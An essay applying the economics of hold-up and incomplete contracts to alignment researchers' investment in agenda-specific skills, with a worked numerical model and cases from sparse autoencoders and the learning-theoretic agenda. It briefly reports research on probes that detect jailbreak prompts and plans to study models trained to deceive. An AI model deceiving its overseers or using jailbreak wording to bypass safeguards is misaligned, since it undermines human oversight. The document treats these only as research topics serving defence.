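# Why researchers may underinvest in skills tied to one research agenda

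## Research agendas, specialised skills and incomplete contracts

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems, including systems more capable than people, act as their developers and users intend. This is difficult partly because a model can do well on its training task and still act unsafely in a different setting, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Learning Theory* explains. Researchers disagree about how to solve the problem. Many work within a research agenda, which is a programme of work that usually runs for several years and has one set of questions, methods and assumptions.

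Researchers who work on an agenda learn skills that may have little use outside it. Their employer or funder can drop the agenda, or keep it but give them less of the reward than they had hoped for. Economists who study contracts predict that people who expect this will invest less in such skills than would be best for everyone involved. They developed this argument in labour economics and the theory of the firm, using apprentices, machinists and car factories as examples.

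### What two agendas require

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists dozens of agendas. One of the larger ones is sparse coding, a method used in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations, and each number usually contributes to many unrelated concepts. Researchers in sparse coding train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each list as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. They hope that each entry, or "feature", will match a single concept that a person can recognise, and that some features will reveal deception or other misbehaviour.

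Doing this well takes skill. The researcher has to choose the size of the dictionary and how many entries may be active at once, and weigh both against how faithfully the sum reproduces the original numbers. There are several rival designs, including transcoders and crosscoders, and a dedicated benchmark. Two autoencoders trained on the same data can end up with different features, and researchers have found seemingly interpretable features in networks whose weights were still random. Someone with two years' experience of the method knows when to worry about each of these pitfalls. That person could use the underlying programming and linear algebra anywhere in machine learning, but their judgement about autoencoders mostly wouldn't transfer.

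The learning-theoretic agenda, led by Vanessa Kosoy, requires very different preparation. *Agent Foundations*, a page from MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, describes the agenda's aim as a mathematical theory of agents that are roughly rational and have limited computing power. The *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* starts with eight textbooks on mathematics and theoretical computer science, including computational complexity, functional analysis, probability and category theory. It then covers the theory of machine learning and of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. A doctoral student in theoretical computer science might read much of this anyway.

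The agenda's own material, towards the end of the list, includes a framework called infra-Bayesianism. An ordinary Bayesian learner assigns probabilities to a set of hypotheses about the world, and can go wrong if the set doesn't include the true one. Infra-Bayesianism offers other ways to model beliefs and make decisions in that situation, as Brittany Gelb explains in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*. Arb Research estimated that the agenda had the equivalent of three full-time people, compared with 50 to 100 for sparse coding.

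An agenda-specific skill is knowledge or technique worth more inside one research agenda than in any other work the researcher could do. A portable skill keeps most of its value when the researcher changes agenda or employer. Depth is the amount of agenda-specific skill that a researcher or field has built up. Most skills fall somewhere between agenda-specific and portable, and a researcher may not know in advance where a given one will fall. For example, a proof technique learned for one theory sometimes turns out to work in another.

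### Who pays for training

The standard account of such investments starts with Gary Becker's *Investment in Human Capital* (1962), which distinguishes general from specific training. General training raises a worker's productivity in many firms besides the one that provides it. For example, a machinist who learned the trade in the army can use it in a steel or aircraft firm. Specific training raises productivity more in the firm that provides it than elsewhere, and completely specific training has no value elsewhere. Examples include learning how a particular organisation works and training as an astronaut.

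Becker concluded that competition between employers leaves trainees to pay for general training, typically by accepting a lower wage while they learn. If rivals would pay a trained worker the full value of the new skill, the firm that provided the training has to match them or lose the worker. Either way it earns nothing on the training, so it will not bear the cost.

With completely specific training no rival bids for the skill, and one might expect the firm to pay for everything and keep the whole return. But then the worker earns only the going market wage and has no particular reason to stay, and a resignation wipes out the firm's investment. If the worker had paid for everything instead, a layoff would wipe out the worker's. Becker concluded that the two sides will share. Let C be the full cost of the training, MP what the worker could have produced without spending time on it, and a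 the fraction of the return that the firm collects. The wage during training is then

W = MP − (1 − a)C.

The worker pays a fraction 1 − a of the training cost and later receives the same fraction of the return. If the training costs $50,000 and a is 0.6, the worker gives up $20,000 in wages and the firm pays the other $30,000.

Yet employers sometimes pay for general training. Kessler and Lülfesmann (2002), in *The Theory of Human Capital Revisited*, cite an estimate that German employers in 1985 spent a net 12,300 marks on each apprentice, although apprentices finish with a certificate that employers accept nationwide. They argue that general and firm-specific training interact. A worker who also has firm-specific skills is worth more to the present employer than to any other, and the worker and employer must bargain over the difference. Under some conditions, further general training then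 raises the worker's pay by less than it raises output, so the firm keeps part of the gain.

For researchers, Becker's scheme has a different weak point. The employer and the researcher can share the cost through the wage only if both know what it is. Much of the cost of depth is effort and attention, such as working through a proof instead of trusting it, or spending a month on why an autoencoder fails instead of moving to a problem that will yield a paper. The employer pays the same salary in either case and often cannot tell which the researcher did. The researcher can therefore end up bearing that part of the cost alone while sharing the return.

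### Tied to an agenda or tied to an employer

In Becker's account, specific training is tied to one firm. But several employers may pursue the same research agenda, so the value of a skill can depend on the agenda, the employer, both or neither.

| Skill | If the agenda ends everywhere | If the researcher changes employer |
|---|---|---|
| General programming and statistics | Keeps its value | Keeps its value |
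| Judging the features of a sparse autoencoder | Loses much of it | Keeps its value where the new employer uses the method |
| Knowing one company's internal training software | Keeps its value there | Loses much of it |
| Running one agenda's tools on one company's private models | Loses much of it | Loses much of it |

Becker noted that some skills are neither fully general nor specific to one firm. Carpentry is useful mainly in the construction industry, and French legal training mainly in France. Trainees tend to pay for such skills themselves, because no single firm could readily collect the return. Once trained, they are less likely than other workers to leave the industry or country, though they may change firms within it.

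Skill in sparse coding, like skill in carpentry, is useful to many employers. Arb Research lists the funders of sparse coding as "everyone, roughly", so a researcher whose employer offers too little can look for another that uses the method. This competition protects the researcher's share of the reward. It also limits the loss when one organisation gives the method lower priority, as Google DeepMind's interpretability team did with sparse autoencoders in 2025, but it offers no protection if the whole field abandons the method.

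Becker pointed out that when a single employer controls an occupation, training for it becomes firm-specific in effect. A research agenda with three full-time staff is close to that position. A funder, rather than the employer, may also have the power to end such an agenda. Kosoy had planned a mentorship programme for newcomers to the learning-theoretic agenda in 2025 but cancelled it for lack of money.

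### What an employment contract leaves out

An employer might like to promise a researcher that it will continue a research agenda if the researcher learns it deeply. But an employment contract cannot specify either the learning or the continuation in a form that a court could enforce.

A contract can require a researcher to work certain hours, take a course and perhaps write a number of papers, but the researcher can do all of this with a shallow grasp of the subject. Becker made the general point in 1962 that an enforceable contract can at best fix the hours of a job, not the quality of performance. Close colleagues may know who has mastered the material, but a judge would need proof that an outsider could assess. Economists therefore distinguish what the parties can observe from what they can verify in court.

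The employer's promise to continue an agenda is no easier to write. An agenda's value in five years depends on future results, the kind of AI systems developers are building by then, and how well rival approaches do. An unconditional promise could oblige the employer to fund a dead end, which would be bad for alignment research and possibly for the researcher too. A promise to continue "while the agenda remains promising" would leave a court to decide a scientific question on which experts disagree.

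An incomplete contract omits some future events or actions because the parties cannot foresee, describe or prove them in court. It still binds them on the points it covers, such as salary and notice. Long fixed terms would fill part of the gap by insuring the employee against layoff and the firm against resignation. Becker found such terms rare in the United States outside the military and the entertainment industry, largely because courts had regarded them as a form of involuntary servitude.

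### Hold-up

Gaps in a contract matter most after one side has made an investment that it cannot take back. The other side can then use that sunk investment to bargain for a larger share of what it produces, which is called hold-up. The textbook case is General Motors and Fisher Body, a maker of car bodies. *Asset specificity and holdups*, by the economist Benjamin Klein, describes how Fisher expanded greatly in 1919 to supply General Motors, which could then have forced the price down by threatening to buy elsewhere. To prevent this, General Motors agreed to buy all its closed bodies from Fisher for ten years, at cost plus a margin. But the agreement did not cover where Fisher would build its plants, and in 1922 General Motors wanted new ones next to its own assembly plants. In Klein's account, Fisher resisted until General Motors agreed to provide half of the additional capital. The price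 formula did not change, so Fisher made a much higher profit. Fisher had used the contract that protected it against hold-up to hold up General Motors, which bought the rest of the company in 1926. Ronald Coase and others dispute this history. Coase showed that Fisher did build all its new plants of 1922–24 beside General Motors' own, and argued that concern for future business usually deters hold-up. Klein replies that Fisher only threatened not to build there, and that the hold-up was the new terms it obtained.

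Hold-up can occur when events fall outside the contract and one party gains more from pressing its advantage than it loses in reputation. Neither party has to lie, and Klein objects to definitions that make deceit part of hold-up.

A researcher can end up in Fisher's position. Suppose an employer hires someone to work on an agenda, and the researcher spends two years developing specialised skill in it. The skill is now worth 100 a year inside the agenda and 20 in the best alternative. The researcher cannot recover the two years, and the extra 80 a year exists only while the two keep working together. When they next discuss pay, computing resources, credit or freedom to choose problems, the employer can offer terms that leave the researcher only a little better off than leaving would. The employer can also cancel the agenda. Cancelling for sound scientific reasons is not hold-up, but the researcher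 still loses the 80 a year, and an employer who bears none of that loss may cancel too readily.

How badly the researcher fares depends on the outside option, the best position the researcher could take if the present job or agenda ended. In Kessler and Lülfesmann's bargaining model, the outside option sets a floor on the wage. A worker with equal bargaining power who produces 100 gets 50 if the best outside wage is 40, and 60 if it is 60. In other models, the worker gets the outside wage plus a share of any output above it. In either version, agenda-specific study improves the outside option much less than portable study does, so a researcher who expects hard bargaining has a reason to prefer portable study.

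Researchers can also put pressure on their employer, since the only person who understands an agenda's methods can threaten to resign halfway through a project. In Kessler and Lülfesmann's model, the firm pays for specific training and the worker gets part of the return.

Some reluctance to specialise is sensible, because agendas do fail. Economists speak of underinvestment only when people invest less than would be best for all parties together, given the risks. Hold-up theory concerns this shortfall. Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian set out the Fisher Body case in 1978 and argued that firms merge to escape such bargaining. Oliver Williamson made asset specificity central to a general theory of how firms organise their dealings, and counted human skills among the assets. In 1984 Paul Grout formally modelled wage bargaining in which a firm that cannot make a binding agreement with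 a union invests too little, because the union will claim part of the return. In 1986 Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart turned to ownership. An asset's owner decides everything the contract leaves open, so ownership should tend to go to the side whose investment matters more. Hart and John Moore extended the argument in 1990 to groups of people, including employees who own nothing but need access to someone else's assets to be productive. Theorists still disagree about whether cleverer contracts could remove the problem.

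General Motors ended its difficulties with Fisher by buying the company. An employer cannot buy a researcher, and as Becker observed, nobody can use a researcher's skills without the researcher's permission. But the employer can own the models and computers that the research requires. If a researcher who specialises in the inner workings of one company's unreleased models leaves, they keep their knowledge but lose access to the models.

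## A worked model of underinvestment in skills

A small model can separate hold-up from ordinary caution. Its numbers are illustrations, not estimates for any real agenda.

The original contract does not settle any of the following steps. First, a researcher decides how deeply to learn an agenda's methods, and puts in the time and effort to learn them. Later, the organisation either continues the agenda or ends it. If the agenda continues, the researcher and the organisation bargain over the rewards, which include credit and resources as well as pay. If it ends, the researcher takes the skill elsewhere.

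| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| e | Depth, the amount of agenda-specific skill | The researcher's choice |
| v | Value of one unit of depth inside the agenda | 10 |
| λ | Portability, the share of that value that survives when the agenda ends | 0.4 |
| p | Continuation probability, the chance that the agenda is still running when the skill would pay off | 0.8 |
| β | Bargaining share, the researcher's share of the skill's extra value inside the agenda | 0.5 |

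The researcher gives up e²/2 in time, effort and other opportunities to reach depth e. Each unit of depth therefore requires giving up more than the one before. Going from depth 1 to depth 2 requires 1.5, while going from 8 to 9 requires 8.5.

If the agenda ends, each unit of depth is worth λv, or 4, and the researcher keeps all of it. If the agenda continues, each unit is worth 10. The researcher could still get 4 by leaving, so the two sides bargain over the other 6. With β at 0.5, they take 3 each, so the researcher gets 7 per unit.

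### What the researcher chooses

The researcher has to decide before knowing what will happen to the agenda. The expected return on each unit of depth is

v[λ + pβ(1 − λ)] = 10 × (0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6) = 6.4.

The researcher's expected payoff is therefore 6.4e − e²/2. At depth e, a little more depth changes this payoff by 6.4 − e per unit, so the researcher keeps learning until e reaches 6.4. The formula for the return per unit of depth therefore also gives the depth the researcher chooses.

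If the researcher and the organisation could decide together, they would count the whole of the extra value and ignore how they divide it. Their best depth is

v[λ + p(1 − λ)] = 10 × (0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 8.8.

If the agenda were certain to continue, the best depth would be 10. The fall from 10 to 8.8 is sensible caution, because the agenda has a one-in-five chance of ending, and the skill would then lose most of its value. The further fall from 8.8 to 6.4 is the bargaining gap, which arises because the researcher puts in all the effort for each unit of depth but gets only part of what it produces. The gap is vp(1 − β)(1 − λ), which is 2.4 here.

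The joint surplus, meaning the expected value of the skill minus the cost of learning it, falls from 38.72 to 35.84. Depth drops by 27% but the surplus by only 7%, because the units the researcher skips cost nearly as much as they are worth.

If the researcher increased depth from 6.4 to 8.8, the researcher's payoff would fall by 2.88 and the organisation's would rise by 5.76, so a payment of 4 from the organisation to the researcher would leave both better off. But the payment would have to depend on the researcher reaching 8.8, which no court could check. If the organisation simply adds 4 to the salary, it may attract better people or keep them longer, but in this model the researcher's best choice is still 6.4.

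The size of the gap depends on how the bargaining works. In Kessler and Lülfesmann's model, the outside option only sets a lower limit on the wage. Equal bargaining then gives the researcher half of the 10, or 5, because that is more than the 4 available elsewhere. The expected return drops to 4.8 and the bargaining gap grows to 4.

### Giving the researcher the whole gain

When β is 1, the bargaining gap disappears. *The Hold-Up Problem, Innovations, and Limited Liability* (Schmitz, 2012) describes the standard result that an inventor whose work has no value outside one relationship invests nothing if they have no bargaining power and the efficient amount if they have all of it.

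One difficulty with this cure is that the organisation also invests. It may build software, train newcomers or buy equipment that suits only this agenda, and with β at 1 it would get none of the extra value that the researcher's depth creates. Malcomson (1997), in *Contracts, Hold-Up, and Labor Markets*, reviewed the theory and concluded that contracts which lead both employer and employee to make efficient specific investments are problematic. He suggested that one side should make all such investments where possible. This is rarely possible for research skills, because the researcher has to do the learning even if the employer pays for the course.

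Underinvestment also depends on the kind of contract. Schmitz considers an inventor with no savings who must put in further effort, unseen by the customer, to turn an innovation into a product. The customer cannot fine the inventor for failure, so it has to offer a reward for success that exceeds the cost of the effort. This excess is larger when development takes more effort, so the inventor may gain a lot from an innovation that is hard to develop and only slightly more valuable. In one of Schmitz's numerical examples, the better innovation adds 3 to the total surplus but about 4.1 to the payoff of an inventor with no bargaining power, who then invests too much.

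### Why a risky agenda is not enough for hold-up

A researcher might choose to learn less because the agenda may be cancelled, and that could be a sensible response to its prospects. The table shows what happens as justified cancellation becomes more likely, with everything else unchanged.

| p | Researcher's choice | Joint optimum | Sensible caution | Bargaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 3 |
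| 0.8 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 0.4 | 5.2 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0 |

The bargaining gap shrinks as the agenda becomes more likely to end. Hold-up requires extra value to divide, and an agenda that is about to end produces none for the organisation to take. Other things equal, the gap is largest when everyone expects the agenda to continue.

The researcher also responds less to the risk than would be best. When p falls by 0.1, the joint optimum falls by 0.6 but the researcher's choice falls by only 0.3, because half of the lost value would have gone to the organisation. Evidence that researchers avoid insecure agendas therefore doesn't show hold-up. A better test of hold-up would compare people who face the same p but expect different shares of the gain.

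### Three ways in which cancellation matters

An organisation can threaten to close an agenda to get better terms, and then continue it. The threat works if the researcher believes the organisation has a good alternative use for the money or the computers. In the model, a successful threat lowers β and does not change p.

Sometimes the organisation closes an agenda because the research has failed or another approach now looks better. A higher chance of this lowers both p and the joint optimum.

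The organisation may also close an agenda that is still worth continuing, because it ignores what the researcher will lose. Suppose the researcher has reached a depth of 6.4. If the agenda continues, the skill's extra value is 38.4, split equally so that each side gets 19.2. To continue, the organisation would have to give up computing and other projects worth 25 in total. It compares that 25 with its own 19.2 and cancels, although the agenda is worth 38.4 to the two sides together.

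All three can lead to exactly the same behaviour, as a comparison with the original case shows.

| What changes | Researcher's choice | Joint optimum | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats lower β from 0.5 to 0.25 | 5.2 | 8.8 | 3.6 |
| Worse prospects lower p from 0.8 to 0.4 | 5.2 | 6.4 | 1.2 |
| Disregard for the researcher's loss lowers p from 0.8 to 0.4 | 5.2 | 8.8 | 3.6 |

Someone who saw only that the researcher's depth had fallen from 6.4 to 5.2 could not tell which of these had happened or what to do about it. Keeping the agenda alive would be a mistake if its prospects really were worse, and it would not solve the problem if the cause were threats.

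### The cancellation gap and the spillover gap

In the original example, the researcher expects the agenda to continue with probability 0.8. Suppose this probability would be 0.9 if the organisation took the researcher's loss into account. The joint optimum would then be 10 × (0.4 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 9.4, and the cancellation gap is 9.4 − 8.8 = 0.6.

For simplicity, the model treats p as fixed. In practice, p may depend on depth, because an agenda is worth more when its researchers understand it well, which gives an organisation more reason to keep it. A researcher who expects this has an extra reason to learn.

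People outside the organisation may also benefit. Other laboratories can use a published method for finding deception in a model, and the public gains if those laboratories' systems become safer. Suppose outsiders gain 2 for each unit of depth while the agenda continues, and pay nothing for it. With p at 0.9, this adds an expected benefit of 1.8 per unit, which raises the best depth from 9.4 to 11.2. This increase of 1.8 in the best depth is the spillover gap. The new optimum is above 10, the best depth if the agenda were certain to continue, because that figure didn't include the benefit to outsiders.

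The researcher thus chooses 6.4, which is 4.8 less than would be best for everyone. Of this shortfall, bargaining accounts for 2.4, careless cancellation for 0.6 and spillovers for 1.8. This breakdown depends partly on the order of the calculation. If the organisation first stopped cancelling too readily, p would rise to 0.9 and the researcher would choose 6.7. The bargaining gap would then grow from 2.4 to 2.7, because there would be more to bargain over.

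Xie (2026), in *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms*, uses almost the same algebra to separate hold-up from spillovers for developers who build AI agents on a platform that one company owns. The developers write workflows, connect tools and accumulate a record of completed tasks, much of which is useless elsewhere. The company can then raise its fees or send them less work. As in the model above, the cost of investment rises with the square of the amount invested.

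Let r be what another unit of investment would earn the developer elsewhere, F′ its direct value on the platform, and G′ the value it adds through other developers' agents. For example, an agent that handles payments may earn little itself but allow a purchasing agent to complete its orders. If the platform has all the bargaining power, the developer's return on another unit falls short of its full value by

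(F′ − r) + G′.

The part in brackets is due to hold-up, and G′ is the spillover. Even if the platform protected all of the direct value, so that r equalled F′, developers would still invest too little as long as G′ was positive. Xie also considers developers with some bargaining power, θ. Without spillovers, the shortfall is then (1 − θ)(F′ − r). If F′ is 10, r is 4 and θ is 0.5, the shortfall is 3, the same as the bargaining gap in the researcher's case when p is 1.

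Xie concludes that hold-up and spillovers need different remedies. A limit on later fees, or a right to take the task record to a rival platform, protects the developer's direct return. Payments for the value an agent adds to others address the spillover. The same distinction applies to researchers, since better protection against hold-up by their employer would give them no share of what outsiders gain. But Xie's platform has a commercial reason to encourage investment with spillovers, because it collects some of the value one agent adds to others, while an organisation that funds alignment research may collect nothing from the people its work protects. Xie's results are theoretical, and the numerical examples do not describe an actual platform.

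### Dislike of risk

So far the researcher has cared only about the average payoff. But most people would give up some expected income to avoid a large loss. A researcher whose specialism may become obsolete has a lot to lose, and so has a separate reason to learn less.

In the example, each unit of depth pays the researcher 7 if the agenda continues and 4 if it ends. The variance of the payoff, a standard measure of its spread, is 1.44e². A common way to represent dislike of risk is to subtract k/2 times the variance from the expected payoff, where a larger k means a stronger dislike. The researcher then chooses

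e = 6.4 / (1 + 1.44k).

With k at 0.1, depth falls from 6.4 to about 5.6. An organisation with many projects can bear this risk more easily than one person. If it could fully insure the researcher without weakening the reasons to learn, the joint optimum would still be 8.8, so some of this caution is wasteful too. But the caution comes from a lack of insurance, and it would exist even if the organisation never took advantage of the researcher.

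Raising the bargaining share can increase the risk. With β at 1, each unit pays 10 if the agenda continues and 4 if it ends. A researcher who doesn't mind risk would choose 8.8. One with k at 0.1 would again choose about 5.6, so doubling β alone has almost no effect on this researcher, because the larger reward comes with more risk. Severance pay or another job in the same organisation would instead reduce the loss when an agenda ends.

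### Could the two sides renegotiate?

One objection to the cancellation example is that both sides could have gained by renegotiating. The agenda was worth 38.4 and cost 25 to continue, so cancelling it wasted 13.4. Continuation was worth 19.2 to the researcher, who could have offered the organisation 10 of that. The organisation would then have received 29.2 for its cost of 25, and the researcher would still have been 9.2 better off than after leaving.

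If both sides know all these figures, they have every reason to make the deal. In *Contract Form, Wage Flexibility and Employment*, Lemieux, MacLeod and Parent point to a known theoretical result that parties with the same information will renegotiate an incomplete contract rather than separate wastefully, but the prospect of renegotiation makes their earlier investment inefficient.

Suppose renegotiation always rescues the agenda when it is worth rescuing, so that p rises to 0.9, but the researcher gives up the whole bargaining share each time. The joint optimum is now 9.4. The researcher gets nothing from the rescued cases beyond the outside value, so their investment stays at 6.4. The cancellation gap has gone, but the bargaining gap has grown from 2.4 to 3.

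Renegotiation can also fail. Lemieux and colleagues consider workers who cannot observe how productive they are to the firm. If these workers agreed to a pay cut whenever the firm claimed hard times, the firm could do so every year. They therefore refuse, and the firm dismisses fixed-wage workers when their productivity falls below the wage, including some who would have stayed for less. A researcher is in a similar position when an organisation says it needs the computers for something else, because the researcher usually can't see how much that other project is worth.

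Survey data from 1976 to 1998 on 3,053 American men who headed households fit this account. Among those on fixed wages, each extra percentage point of county unemployment went with about 11 fewer hours of work a year and no clear change in wages. Those whose jobs included bonuses or commissions earned about 0.7% less per hour for each extra point, with no clear change in hours. Pay that moves with the firm's fortunes seems to save some jobs, although a fall in demand for a firm's products is easier to recognise than a loss of scientific promise. But Malcomson noted that, when one side has private information, fixed wages may cause fewer wasteful separations than employment that either side can end or change at will.

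Davis and Krolikowski (2023), in *Sticky Wages on the Layoff Margin*, give more direct evidence that employers and workers often don't try to renegotiate. They surveyed people in Illinois who had just started to receive unemployment benefits. Most of the 2,777 respondents said they would have accepted a pay cut of 5 to 10% to keep their jobs, and a third would have accepted 25%. Yet hardly any had discussed a cut with their employer. Asked why, nearly four in ten didn't know, and about as many thought a cut would not have saved the job. About 16% said cuts would have hurt morale or driven away the best workers.

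Davis and Krolikowski then estimated that in about a quarter of the layoffs, some pay cut would have been both small enough for the worker to accept and large enough to save the job. The estimate depends on workers' beliefs about what would have satisfied the employer, and only 9.1% of those invited answered the survey. It also covers only people who lost their jobs, so it cannot show how often a pay cut prevents a layoff. Still, if employers commonly proposed cuts, some proposals would have failed, and workers who had received them would have appeared in the survey. Davis and Krolikowski point out that private information doesn't fully explain the silence either, because one would expect the two sides at least to talk after a setback that both could see.

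Davis and Krolikowski's test concerns a bargain between one worker and one employer, but a research agenda may need a whole team. If two key engineers leave, a pay cut for the remaining theorist will not keep the agenda going. The team's salaries may also be small compared with its computing bill, so even large pay cuts would not cover the cost. And part of what a researcher loses may be a reputation in the field or the satisfaction of finishing a project, which the researcher cannot offer the organisation as payment.

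Che and Sákovics (2004), in *A Dynamic Theory of Holdup*, showed that hold-up need not cause underinvestment if the two sides are patient enough and can keep investing until they agree on terms. Many researchers do learn while their terms are still open, so a model with a single round of learning may exaggerate how much they underinvest. The model fits better when someone has to study for two years before producing anything the organisation can value.

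### When nobody bargains over salaries

Another objection is that many researchers never bargain over pay. A university or laboratory may have a salary scale that applies to everyone. In August 2025 Meta was offering some AI researchers very large sums to leave their employers. Burleigh (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg’s $100 million*, reported that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said it assigns each recruit to a level, does not negotiate that level, and would not respond to such offers individually.

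Surveys suggest that bargaining is common but far from universal. Hall and Krueger (2012), in *Evidence on the Incidence of Wage Posting, Wage Bargaining, and On-the-Job Search*, found that a third of American workers had bargained over pay before accepting their current job. Caldwell, Haegele and Heining (2025), in *Bargaining and Inequality in the Labor Market*, surveyed 772 German firms and used a broader definition, counting a firm as bargaining if it would pay different amounts to people in the same position it considered equally productive, even without haggling. By this measure, 78% of the firms' workers were in posts where individual bargaining was possible. But the typical firm could adjust pay by only 3% for people starting their careers, 7% for experienced staff and 13% for managers.

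A fixed salary scale gives researchers some protection, because the organisation cannot easily cut one person's salary after that person has specialised. But β, which measures how much a researcher's reward rises with depth, can still be low. If people at the same level earn the same salary however well they know the agenda, salary contributes nothing to β. If salary were the only reward, β would be zero and the researcher would choose a depth of 4, which is what the skill's outside value alone justifies.

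The rest of β has to come from other rewards for deeper researchers, who may be promoted, get more credit for results, receive more computing or choose their own problems. The organisation can change most of these without changing anyone's salary. If it moves the computers to another team, for example, the researcher is worse off inside the agenda but can't point to a pay cut.

Satisfaction is harder for an organisation to take away while the agenda continues. Someone who enjoys the work, or who wants AI systems to be safe, has a reason to learn more than their pay justifies. They may also care about benefits to outsiders. A researcher who counts half of the outsiders' gain of 2 per unit would choose 7.2 instead of 6.4.

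Patent data give some idea of how firms share new gains with their staff. In *Who Profits from Patents?*, Kline, Petkova and colleagues compared American firms whose first patent application was initially allowed with similar firms whose first application was initially rejected. A valuable patent raised a firm's surplus (its earnings plus its wage bill) by about $12,400 per employee a year. Workers received about 29 cents of each extra dollar. Those who had been at the firm since the year of the application received about 61 cents, or 48 cents if inventors are excluded.

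With these figures for β, the example gives a depth of 5.4 at 0.29 and 6.9 at 0.61, compared with an optimum of 8.8. The comparison is loose because Kline and colleagues measured how firms share a windfall with their staff, not what one person gets for studying harder, and they left out credit and satisfaction. The firms were also small, with a median of 17 workers in the year they applied. Kline and colleagues think these firms paid experienced staff more because replacing each one cost roughly a new recruit's annual earnings.

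## What a researcher loses when an agenda ends

In the worked example, each unit of depth was worth 10 inside the agenda and 4 outside it, and the bargaining gap was 2.4. With the other numbers unchanged, the gap is 4(1 − λ), where λ is the fraction of depth's value that remains outside the agenda. If depth had kept its full value outside, there would have been no gap, because a researcher who disliked the organisation's terms could have left without losing anything. So the importance of hold-up in research depends on how much of a specialist's skill is useful in other work.

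Evidence on realistic values of λ comes from labour economics, one large AI company and academic science, but none of it measures λ directly.

### General skills in unusual combinations

Lazear (2003), in *Firm-Specific Human Capital*, doubted that knowing how one company works could be worth much compared with knowing a profession. Yet in many studies, pay rises almost as fast with years in the same firm as with years of work overall. Lazear suggested that every skill may be general, meaning other firms use it too, but that firms need different amounts of each.

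Lazear's example is a Silicon Valley start-up that sold tax software. Its managers had to know some tax law, economics and Java programming. Many employers want each of these skills, but very few want all three in the same proportions. A manager who left would probably find a job that used two of them but not the third.

In the formal version there are two skills, A and B. A job that puts weight w on the first and 1 − w on the second pays wA + (1 − w)B. The worker learns both before finding out whether the present job will last. It lasts with probability p, and otherwise the worker moves to a job with a different weight. The worker keeps learning A until the cost of a little more equals its expected weight,

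pw₁ + (1 − p)w₂,

where w₁ is the weight in the present job and w₂ is the average weight in the jobs the worker might move to. The same rule applies to B, with 1 − w in place of w.

Suppose A is skill in working with a model's activations and B is skill in general machine-learning engineering. An interpretability agenda puts a weight of 0.9 on A, p is 0.8, and learning costs (A² + B²)/2. The table shows the results for three values for the next job.

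| Weight on A in the next job | Amount learned of A and B | Value in the agenda | Value in the next job | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.86 and 0.14 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 0.82 and 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 66% |
| 0.3 | 0.78 and 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 54% |

The last column corresponds to λ and is highest in the first row, even though that researcher has specialised the most. Lazear derived the same result for a thick market, where a worker who loses a job gets several offers and can choose the closest match. Specialising is less risky for these workers because another employer will probably want nearly the same mix of skills. With a λ of 0.82, the bargaining gap in the earlier example would be about 0.7 instead of 2.4.

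Lazear also simulated the model with randomly chosen weights on the two skills. When the weights were spread evenly between 0 and 1 and workers had only a 30% chance of staying, those who moved earned about 91% of what they would have earned by staying. When each job used only one of the two skills and the chance of staying was 90%, they earned about 53%. Workers who expect to stay choose a mix of skills that suits their present employer, so they lose more pay if they leave unexpectedly.

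Evidence about λ is harder to interpret because researchers who fear that their agenda will close may keep their skills broad, and then lose little when it does. A small loss could therefore mean that the agenda's skills are naturally portable, or that people avoided learning the less portable ones.

Poletaev and Robinson, in *Human capital specificity*, found some support for Lazear's view in surveys of displaced workers from 1984 to 2000. They described each job by its mix of four basic skills. Wage losses were more closely associated with a change in this mix than with a change of industry or occupation. But four basic skills are far too few to distinguish one research agenda from another.

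An interpretability researcher combines linear algebra, programming and experimental judgement, a mix useful in several other kinds of work on language models. A theorist on the learning-theoretic agenda needs a rarer mix. Universities hire complexity theorists and AI companies hire reinforcement learning specialists, but few jobs use the whole combination. The theorist's λ could therefore be low even though most of the reading list is ordinary mathematics. By Lazear's reasoning, an employer might have to pay for the theorist to learn some of that mathematics, because the theorist could not count on using all of it in another job.

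The theorist also has to learn infra-Bayesianism, which has almost no use outside the agenda. Lazear treated skills like this as a special case, too minor to explain pay in ordinary firms. Such skills may matter more in a research programme that invents its own mathematics.

### Google DeepMind's change of direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which it judged mainly by how accurately they reproduced a model's activations. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the team's work, Nanda (2025) recalled learning little in the first half of 2024 about whether the method was useful.

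The team then tried the method on a practical task, detecting harmful requests to a chatbot, and Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results in March 2025. They trained detectors on harmful and harmless prompts, some of which included jailbreaks (wording meant to bypass a model's safeguards), and tested the detectors on different datasets with different jailbreaks.

The best detector, a linear probe that computes a weighted sum of all the activations, was nearly perfect even on unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. One that used about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

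Smith and colleagues wrote that this result alone would not have changed their plans, but that other studies had also been disappointing. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried uses that had looked promising, such as spotting poor-quality datasets, and got similar results with simpler methods. Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both studies, so the evidence was not wholly independent.

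The team gave lower priority to fundamental research on sparse autoencoders, which aims to understand and improve the method itself. It planned instead to compare models with one another and to study two kinds of model: those that researchers had deliberately trained to deceive, and those that reason at length before answering. It kept sparse autoencoders as a tool, partly because they had helped it find flaws in its own data.

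By December 2025, Google DeepMind's team had gone further and moved away from trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. As it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it now chose problems for their importance to safety and tried the simplest methods first. It also claimed that the "skills, tools and tastes" of interpretability researchers transfer well to problems outside their traditional field. Its examples included manipulating activations, investigating why a model behaved as it did, and designing experiments when nobody knows the right answer.

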